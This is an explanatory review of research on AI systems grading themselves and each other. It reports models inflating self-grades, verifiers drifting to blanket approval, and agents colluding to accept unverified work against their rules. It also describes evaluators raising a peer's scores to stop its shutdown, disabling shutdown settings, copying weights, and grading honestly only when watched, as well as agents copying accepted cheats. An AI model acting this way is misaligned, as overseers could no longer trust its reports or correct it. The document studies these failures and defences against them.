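A model can also write its grade as part of its output, which makes leniency even easier to learn. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own results from 0 to 1. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement that produces a reward instead of doing the task. If an honest grade would average 0.2, a model that always gives itself 1 gains an extra 0.8 reward per round, however bad its work is.

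Comparing two conditions with the same prompts helps separate the incentive to inflate self-grades from ordinary overconfidence. In one, the model's self-grade was its reward. In the other, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure determined the reward. On news summaries, grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the measured accuracy, was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not.

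The 0.55 is hard to interpret by itself because the outside measure was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good one-sentence summary may share only a few. The difference between the conditions is better evidence, since only the source of the reward changed. Some of that difference comes from a loss of quality. Llama's summaries scored about 0.05 when its own grades set the reward, compared with about 0.20 in a control run with outside rewards and no self-grading.

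Inflation was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, inflation was about 0.20 if the self-grade counted and near zero or negative if it did not. Mistral inflated its grades on single-digit arithmetic while getting 75 per cent of the sums right. Since correct sums earned nothing in that condition, training may have left an existing skill intact.

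Africa and Ting tested only two fairly small models for 500 rounds each. They warn that removing self-grades from the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which could still inflate grades to influence a later decision, such as whether developers deploy them.

### When a model's own consensus is the answer key

*Co-RL* uses each model's most frequent answer as the other's answer key. A simpler method trains one model and rewards each attempt that matches the model's own most frequent answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts at each maths problem. At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. On two of three training sets, it did about as well as training on the correct answers.

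On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the majority-vote reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. A small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) did not prevent the collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a stranger example in a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions. One question asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, and another asked for the top speed of a wheel. In both cases the model derived the correct result in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer. Each attempt earned full reward because all the attempts agreed on 0.

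When a model is rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers, training can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose that, on a single question, the model answers 14 on 40 per cent of its attempts and the correct 12 on 35 per cent. With enough attempts, 14 wins the vote, so training makes it more common and more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

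When a model is rewarded for matching the majority vote of its own attempts, disagreement among those attempts limits the damage from a wrong vote early in training. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and eight attempts give 14 three times and five other wrong answers once each. The vote makes 14 the answer key, but five of the eight rewards are still right, because those attempts deserved 0 and got 0. If all eight attempts give 14, every reward is wrong. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to 80 per cent, although the share of correct answer keys stayed near 70 per cent.

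Pan and colleagues added a verification step to catch errors that the vote misses. The same model checks up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and training keeps the question only if most of the checks pass. The model also learns to verify, using the majority answer as an example of a correct solution and the least common answer as a wrong one. The share of correct answer keys for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 75 to 88 per cent. Across three models, final accuracy after a chance to revise averaged 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with plain majority voting.

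### Rejecting everything, hedging and writing nothing

A verifier can also come to reject almost every solution, right or wrong. Pan and colleagues saw this when they combined majority voting with an existing method in which a model checks and then revises its answers. The final accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B fell from about 45 per cent to nearly zero.

The verifier earned reward for passing solutions that matched the majority and rejecting the rest. Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model learning mostly from wrong solutions, because these vary widely while solutions that reach the majority answer look alike. An imbalance in numbers can also cause a collapse. If 70 per cent of the examples are labelled "wrong", a verifier that rejects everything earns an average reward of 0.70. *CoVerRL* uses equal numbers of both kinds, so the same verifier would earn only 0.50. It also uses a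 different training algorithm, so balance may not be the only reason it avoided the collapse.

A verifier can learn to give uninformative scores even when its training labels are accurate. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to compare pairs of them, using real software tests to determine which programs were correct. As a verifier, the model gave each program a score $v$ between 0 and 1, and the correct score $y$ was 1 if the program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. When the reward increased as $v$ got closer to $y$, the model learned to give every program about 0.5, which avoided large errors but did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

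If the reward for each score is $1 - |v - y|$, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. A verifier with some evidence can do better. If a program has a 60 per cent chance of passing, a score of 1 earns 0.6 on average. The middle score is therefore most tempting early on, when the verifier can barely tell good programs from bad ones. Singh and colleagues changed the reward to

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbf{1}\big[|v_i - y_i| \leq 0.2\big]\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

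where A and B are the two programs. A score now earns nothing unless it is within 0.2 of the correct one, so 0.5 always earns 0 and even a blind guess of 0 or 1 does better.

The other failure was in the generator, which could collapse into writing empty or obviously broken programs. These programs receive no reward as solutions, but the verifier can easily recognise them and get nearly full reward for scoring them near 0. Since one model receives both rewards, it can gain by making its own grading easier. Singh and colleagues therefore train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, so the model gets no verification reward when the generator writes no correct programs.

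With both fixes, the model's first-attempt accuracy on three coding benchmarks was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than that of a model that used the same amount of compute on generation alone.

### Should the verifier stay frozen?

Freezing the grader kept it from becoming lenient in an experiment by Shafayat and colleagues. They saved the original model's majority answers as a fixed answer key and trained on that. Training was much more stable than with a key that kept updating, and accuracy was comparable.

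Two other experiments suggest the opposite. When Pan and colleagues froze the verifier in *CoVerRL*, Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, including from 69.0 to 64.6 per cent on MATH500. Revising an answer after checking it also no longer helped.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found a larger effect. Their method uses the verifier differently depending on how strongly the model's attempts agree:

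- If at least 60 per cent of the attempts agree, the majority answer trains both the generator and the verifier.
- If fewer than 40 per cent agree, the verifier checks the most common answers, and training skips the question if none of them passes.
- In between, the majority answer trains only the generator.

Qwen3-4B solved 18.2 per cent of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, on a single attempt when its verifier was trained alongside it, and 9.8 per cent when the verifier was frozen. Freezing the verifier also reduced the chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts from 47.0 to 28.8 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so these figures are imprecise, but freezing also lowered accuracy on the other four benchmarks tested. Li and colleagues explain that the frozen verifier stayed at its original level while the generator kept changing, and the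 verifier's error rate rose above 35 per cent.

In these experiments, freezing the grader mostly removed the benefit of verification but did not make training collapse. Averaged over Pan and colleagues' four benchmarks, first-attempt accuracy was 36.9 per cent with a learning verifier, 33.4 with a frozen one and 33.1 with plain majority voting. Dash and colleagues found a similar result when they used a fixed copy of Command R7B to grade the checklists. After 200 steps, the trained model's IFEval score was 73.8 per cent, almost unchanged from the start.

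What gets frozen also matters. A saved answer key accepts one answer per question, and no change in style can make another answer match it. But a frozen verifier has to judge solutions unlike any it has seen, and the generator can learn which ones it wrongly accepts. In a related result, Singh and colleagues report that a verifier trained on programs collected before training did worse than one trained on the model's current programs.

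A frozen verifier that is much better than the generator can still be very useful, as the two GPT-OSS models were for Command R7B. Developers without a stronger model face a harder choice, because a weak frozen verifier limits improvement and one that keeps training can drift.

### Why some runs improved and others collapsed

The successful runs with a learning verifier rewarded it for rejecting some answers as well as accepting others. To identify answers to reject, Dash and colleagues used labelled failures, Singh and colleagues used failed software tests, and Pan and colleagues used unpopular answers. In the runs that ended in blanket approval or inflated self-grades, higher grades raised the reward, with no penalty when those grades were wrong. The verifier that rejected everything shows that rejection must also be selective.

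This does not explain why plain majority voting, which has no verifier, can work so well for hundreds of steps despite many wrong answer keys. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this success to training combining many questions into one update. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own answer key accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

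Wrong labels can cancel out if they push the weights in unrelated directions. Thirty unrelated pushes of equal size add up to about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ times one push, while thirty in the same direction add up to 30. Wilson and colleagues derive how far a large batch goes off course, relative to an update from correct labels:

$$R_\perp \to \varepsilon \, \frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

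Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with wrong labels, $s_e$ is the typical size of the errors, and $s_g$ is the typical size of the correct updates. The alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how much the errors and the correct updates, respectively, point in a common direction across questions. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and the deviation disappears, however many labels are wrong.

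In five models, majority-vote errors were about as scattered as random rewards, and the average update pointed in the same direction as one from correct answers. When Wilson and colleagues then flipped up to 30 per cent of the correct rewards at random, the update shrank but kept its direction. The update lost its original direction when they flipped the same share by a common rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

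Length is a shared cue, and here mistakes based on it did far more harm than the same number of random mistakes. The collapsed runs had an extreme form of these errors, since answering 0 to every question or passing every checklist item repeats the same mistake across the whole batch. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when training revisits the same questions until errors on them accumulate. This fits a result from Shafayat and colleagues, whose run on the easier MATH problems also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

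The analysis describes one update at a time, and small differences can add up over many updates. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on correct answers had more accurate majority answers on new problems. They also took their measurements from runs that had not collapsed, so the results don't show how scattered errors turn into a shared habit. Difficulty probably plays a part. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, chosen by how often the model's attempts agreed, accuracy held up through three passes. On hard problems, a model may learn to give the same answer every time more easily than it learns the mathematics.

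## Can models learn to approve each other without any training?

A language-model verifier with a memory can change how it grades even when its weights are frozen. Its context, the text it reads before each reply, contains everything that has happened so far in the interaction, and a record of past verdicts can alter the next one.

### A rule that the agents cannot satisfy

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang built a game to study this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes together. *PROVE*, which uses the same game, describes the steps of an episode:

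1. Each agent does a task of its own with software tools, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. The tools leave a raw log of everything the agent did.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, each at most 200 characters long.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow acceptance only on the basis of the partner's complete, unaltered log.
4. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct, and they learn which verdicts were wrong.
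5. Each agent writes a private note on the episode, which it keeps in memory along with the rest.

Five messages carry about 1,000 characters, but a log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. The log never arrives, so the rules require both agents to reject. An episode counts as collusive if both accept anyway. Across ten models, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 per cent of the ten-episode runs.

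The models differ a good deal in how soon and how steadily they do it. These figures come from ten runs per model:

| Model | Collusive episodes | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
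| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

A pair that starts approving each other in the third episode and never stops would score 80 per cent, so the models at the top of the table start early and rarely stop.

### Why accepting pays

An agent without the log has to guess whether its partner's work is correct. If the work is correct with probability $p$, accepting earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting earns more whenever $p$ is above one-half. With partners that are right 87 per cent of the time, as in *PROVE*, accepting earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting, as the rule requires, earns 1.3. Each agent also receives the points for its partner's verdict, so two agents that accept everything earn an average of 17.4 points each per episode, compared with 2.6 if they both follow the rule.

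Although the points come from ground truth, they still reward blind acceptance when most of the work is correct. The result resembles always-yes collapse, but the weights don't change.

An obvious repair is to punish the acceptance of bad work more heavily. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it is faulty, while rejecting earns $-1$ and $1$ respectively. Blind acceptance still pays more when

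$$p - (1-p)(1+\lambda) > (1-p) - p, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The extra penalty $\lambda$ has to exceed about 11 when the partner is right 87 per cent of the time, 36 at 95 per cent and 196 at 99 per cent. A more accurate partner strengthens the incentive to accept its outputs blindly, so a penalty set for one model would be too small for a more accurate successor. Very large penalties also make training erratic, because a few accepted mistakes outweigh everything else.

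This arithmetic explains the direction of the drift better than the size of the drift. Gemma 4 31B solves 86 per cent of its tasks, so its agents had almost the same incentive as the others, yet they colluded in only 14 per cent of episodes.

Most agents come to act on the incentive through their private notes. After a few rejections that turned out to be "wrong", one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. In the runs that Shi, Zhang and Yang released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6-27B agents wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. After such a note, an agent that was still rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 64 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent after any other note.

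### The habit outlasts the reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what keeps the habit going, using a shorter version of the game with code tasks and two rounds of messages. Cahyono saved 15 runs for each of three models at the point where the pair had accepted each other's unverified work twice, then resumed every run with one thing changed. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

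| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point fine for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

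Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in ten episodes, so the reward starts the collusion, but it doesn't seem to sustain it. With the fine, accepting earns $10p - 10$, which is never more than zero, and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, which is never less than zero. The agents mostly kept accepting at a loss. Since Cahyono resumed only pairs that had colluded fairly quickly, these collusion rates may be higher than for pairs in general.

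After the reward had stopped, replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended mutual acceptance, but only because the new agent always rejected. The old agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one old agent were colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

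### Is it wrong to trust a partner that is usually right?

An agent that accepts is usually correct, so accepting can be seen as sensible inference, with the rule at fault. Cahyono partly agrees, and treats the first acceptances as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that no agent could follow. The agents' continued acceptance afterwards is harder to defend, but even this stopped when Cahyono lifted the character limit, told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faulty work. Agents that had been accepting summaries let through only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

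The rule protects the verdict's value to others, which an agent's own score leaves out. Before any review, 87 of every 100 pieces of work are correct. If the reviewer accepts everything, it approves the 13 faulty pieces too, and the accepted work is still 87% correct. A person who relies on the verdict therefore learns nothing from it and may stop checking. A reviewer that judges by its partner's track record will also be slow to notice if the tasks get harder or the partner gets worse.

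Rejecting everything gives as little information about quality as approving everything, though it does prevent unchecked work from passing as checked. A third verdict, "not checked", would also prevent this without marking correct work as wrong, but the game doesn't have one.

Agents also accept blindly when the rule is possible to follow. *PROVE* reports a version of the game in which agents could send the whole log. Qwen3.6-27B agents received it in 63 per cent of cases, according to a check that ignored punctuation, and accepted without it in another 35 per cent.

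### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

*PROVE*, published in November 2026, is mainly a method for training this behaviour out. It rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Full log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by one point for any value of $p$, so there is no penalty to tune. A simple text comparison decides whether the log arrived, without any model's judgement. Only the weight updates use the new reward. During training, the agents still see the original points and read that their rejections were wrong.

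The method also gives each message credit for the verdicts it affects, and each private note credit for the agent's next verdict. The steps in which an agent solves its own task earn +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. This task reward matters because each agent uses the same weights to solve tasks and to review. After four updates, a version without this reward solved 80.8 per cent of its tasks, compared with 86.7 per cent for the full method.

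The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode interactions and tested it on ten unseen task sequences, each run for the full ten episodes. Collusive episodes fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. Task success went from 87.0 to 86.5 per cent, a difference well within chance. Collusion also stayed below 2 per cent when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

The researchers paired a trained agent with an untrained one to see whether the improvement depended on having a trained partner. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for an untrained agent in the same position. Its untrained partner still did so in 69.0 per cent, so the trained agent kept its resistance without a trained partner but did not pass it on.

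The trained agents still received messages saying that most of their rejections were "wrong". They wrote a note loosening the rule after 32 per cent of these messages, down from 78 per cent, and the next verdict followed the note only 9 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent.

The reward is better at making agents insist on the log than at making them read it. Once a log has arrived, a reviewer that accepts the work without reading the log earns $2p - 1$ on average, or 0.74 at $p = 0.87$, while perfect checking earns 1. *PROVE* reports that, across both versions of the game, reviewers rejected 25.0 per cent of faulty work before training and 70.4 per cent after. Most of the gain came from the version where no log could arrive and trained agents rejected nearly everything. Where the log could be sent, the reported percentages imply that trained agents rejected 13 of 28 faulty pieces and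 untrained agents 8 of 26, a difference that could easily be chance.

The recipe also needs training tasks with known answers, and a rule whose evidence a program can recognise. The rule could be "Approve code only after the tests pass", but not one that calls for a convincing argument.

### Raising the marks of a peer that faces shutdown

A grader can be lenient even when it gains nothing from it. In the 2026 study *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a model evaluated another AI agent whose work fell below the required standard, and a low score meant the agent would be shut down. The evaluator was not instructed to protect anyone and only had information about its past interactions with the agent.

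All eight models in the study, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected the other agent in some way. According to Fortune (2026), they raised its scores above the shutdown threshold, edited settings to disable the shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. They did more to protect agents that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but that maximum covers all these behaviours together and gives little indication of how often the models raised scores.

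Some evaluators graded accurately when they thought people were monitoring them and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. This is much better evidence of deliberate behaviour than a generous mark, but it doesn't establish the motive. In a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". In a later comparison, four models protected a human employee who would be fired for a low score about as much as they protected an AI agent, which fits the first explanation better.

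Two models that grade each other could face the same situation if developers use the grades to decide which one to retire. Developers can at least avoid telling the models what a low grade will lead to.

### Copying an accepted shortcut

Approval can also spread cheating to agents that took no part in the original exchange. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and asked agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Agents could see their teammates' submissions in a shared file. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, which was possible only by cheating.

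Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The accepted cheat might act as permission, or it might show agents a method that works. To separate these explanations, Vaid changed the label and kept the code the same. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Approval therefore matters, but most agents copied the code even after the approval was withdrawn.

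A reliable grader did not solve the problem either. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw one went on to cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop the cheating from spreading.

Warnings worked better when the cheat had not already been marked as accepted. After a teammate posted a warning in the group chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted. Models also differed, as they did in the verification game. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

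Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind experiment without a planted cheat. In it, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems under instructions not to cheat (Import AI, 2026). The system added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that browsed the library for techniques found fraudulent proofs and copied the trick, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Nine per cent of the agents dismissed the rules outright, and another 5 per cent cheated after first refusing. One of the latter had seen others go unpunished and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Twenty-four per cent reported the cheating, and the remaining 62 per cent never noticed it.

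### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model can coordinate with no example to follow, because they tend to make the same choice when they read the same prompt. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, measured this with a quiz. Each copy's notes held the answers to two of the four questions, and the rules forbade sharing answers. The copies could all edit a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's page only by guessing its exact title. The prompt did not identify the other players as copies.

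Averaged over five models, copies that lacked an answer found one on the wiki and used it in 17 per cent of cases when two copies played, and in 56 per cent when 128 did. Part of the rise is simple probability. If each copy that holds an answer has a chance $\pi$ of posting it under the title that another copy will look up, the chance that at least one of $h$ such copies does so is

$$1 - (1-\pi)^h$$

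With $\pi = 0.1$, this is 10 per cent for one holder and 57 per cent for eight. A fuller version of the calculation, based only on games between two copies, predicted the rates for groups of up to 16 to within about 2 percentage points.

Larger groups mostly shared more answers than predicted, partly because copies responded to what others had already posted. Gemma 3 27B posted its answer 38 per cent of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68 per cent after reading one with 32 to 63. With 128 copies, the rate of forbidden sharing ranged from 13 per cent for Qwen3-32B, which rarely posted anything, to 93 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

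Tan and colleagues studied how often models gave matching answers in a quiz, without any grading. But a generator and a verifier made from the same model could coordinate in the same way if both happen to treat a certain phrase or layout as a sign of good work. Neither would have to learn that cue from the other. Mixing models made matches less likely in the quiz. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B chose the same title with probability 0.64 and two copies of Qwen3-8B with probability 0.30, but one of each did so with probability only 0.054. All the mixed groups gave fewer matching answers than the average of the two single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the copies.

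## Can a scoring rule reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer?

The peer-prediction rules for essay graders need a short list of possible marks, such as "good" and "bad". Language models mostly write free text, in which two honest answers rarely match word for word. But a language model can estimate how probable any piece of text is. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses these estimates to score whole answers without knowing which are correct.

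### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Two participants, the source and the target, answer the same question separately. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source earns

$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 0.30. If reading the source's answer raises that probability to 0.60, the source scores $\ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69$. If the source argues convincingly for something false and the probability falls to 0.10, the source scores $\ln(0.10/0.30) = -1.10$. The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's final score is its average score as a source.

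A source can score well without agreeing with the target. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in their slides for the paper with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. It turns four times, though the obvious answer is three. Someone who knows this can guess that many people will say three, but someone who says three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. A well-informed answer should therefore help the expert predict other answers, including mistaken ones.

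In practice, the expert first reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers to learn how the two sets of answers relate. It then calculates the probability of the target's actual text, which is typically several hundred words long and includes the reasoning.

### What the theorem promises

Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Distorting an answer cannot increase it:

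$$I(f(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y)$$

Here $X$ is the source's private answer, $Y$ is the target's, and $f$ is any rule for turning a private answer into a report. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) builds a general family of payment rules on this inequality. The inequality allows ties. A pair that swaps "good" and "bad" loses no information, so it can earn as much as an honest pair.

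The theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Models with different training will not agree exactly. A second theorem therefore allows their beliefs to differ, provided that the pool is large and varied. It promises less: a participant can gain at most a small amount $\epsilon$ by being dishonest alone, but other equilibria might pay more than honesty. The numbers of participants and experts must each be at least

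$$\frac{16K}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{\epsilon}+\frac{N}{\delta}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $K$ is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly one answer can predict another and one on how far beliefs can differ. With both limits equal to 1, four possible answers, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Smaller pools may work too, since the formula gives a sufficient size, but the theorem does not cover them. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

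### Why a shared cue can still pay more

These theorems are consistent with the proof by Gao and colleagues that a shared cue can earn a higher score than honesty. In the theorem by Qiu and colleagues, each participant has a single private answer, and every strategy is a way of reporting or distorting that answer. An essay's length is a separate observation, so grading by length is not one of the strategies they compare.

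In the earlier essay game, half the essays are good and each grader is right 80 per cent of the time. Honest graders earn an average score of 0.066, the mutual information between their verdicts. If both graders judge by length instead, each verdict predicts the other perfectly and the average score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, about ten times as much.

A designer who knows the cue can remove its advantage by telling the expert about it in advance. If the expert already knows an essay's length, a verdict based on length adds nothing and earns 0, while an honest verdict still earns 0.066. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly gave the predicting model a synopsis of a research paper, such as its abstract, and rewarded a review of the paper only for what it added. This penalised AI-written reviews more heavily than a score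 that left out the synopsis. The method cannot remove the advantage of a cue that the designer has not noticed.

### What the score did for language models

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to reverse the effect by training it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. Four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, wrote the answers in these pairs. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about one-sixtieth the size. Training on 120,000 pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with seven billion parameters.

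The researchers used fixed pairs of answers, so they tested the score as a filter. Unlike in mutual grading, the participants and the expert did not adapt to one another during training.

The score also helped detect deception. When an ordinary judge faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, its marks separated honest from deceptive answers worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert relies more on the source, which increases the gap between helpful and misleading answers.

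Detecting deception is easier than identifying correct answers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. An ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues also averaged scores and accuracy within narrower domains. The correlation between the two averages was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in science and mathematics.

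Shared mistakes may also contribute. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related rule that picks whichever answer is more popular than the models predicted. The rule should work if a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to miss it, as in the circle puzzle. On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, the rule chose the wrong answer 80 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave models random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. The correlation between some pairs' choices was as high as 0.35, although there was no correct answer. A score for predicting a peer's answers could also reward that agreement.

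Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained models together using a similar score. Three small models answered maths questions in turn, and the last model's answer, written after it had read the others, served as the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points across three benchmarks. However, the score only set the size of each update, and answers that predicted the reference poorly got larger updates. The models therefore had no direct incentive to raise their scores, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave if they had one.

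### When half the participants deceive

Three of the four participants in Qiu and colleagues' training experiment were honest. In a separate test, the researchers varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the average scores.

| Deceivers among four participants | Expert with 7 billion parameters | Expert with 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest participants score higher | Honest participants score higher |
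| 2 | Deceivers score higher | Honest participants score higher |
| 3 | Deceivers score higher | Mixed results |

The deceivers were copies of one model, instructed to give false but convincing answers. Although they had not trained together or agreed on a story, they may have invented similar falsehoods, in which case one falsehood would help to predict another. The larger expert may have been better at learning this pattern from the earlier answers.

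Using the smaller expert, Qiu and colleagues also tested whether a participant would score higher by being honest or deceptive if everyone else's answers stayed the same. Overall, honesty scored higher even when most of the others were deceptive. This is encouraging when one model changes alone, but models that train together can change at the same time. The researchers say their theorems cover deception by one participant, not collusion. In their slides, they ask whether the source, target and expert could all collude, and suggest a large, varied pool as a defence, but they call this closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

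### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different score for simple verdicts. A generator answers questions, and several other models, called discriminators, mark each answer correct or incorrect. The discriminators earn rewards based on one another's verdicts, and the generator earns rewards for matching the majority.

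The score comes from Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*. It divides the answers into two batches. For each batch, it counts how often discriminators A and B give each combination of verdicts, then calculates the determinant of the resulting two-by-two table:

$$D = n_{cc}\,n_{ii} - n_{ci}\,n_{ic}$$

where $n_{ci}$, for example, is the number of answers that A marks correct and B marks incorrect. Suppose A and B both pass two of the four answers in the first batch and both fail the other two. Then $D = 2 \times 2 - 0 = 4$. In the second batch, they both pass two answers and both fail one, and A alone passes the fourth, so $D = 2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0 = 2$. Each discriminator earns the product, 8. If they had both passed everything, each determinant would have been 0.

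Kong proved that honest reporting gives a participant the highest expected payment whatever the others do, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. It needs only four items when there are two possible marks, but it assumes a single private verdict per item. It also explicitly excludes relabelling, such as reporting "correct" whenever the private verdict is "incorrect".

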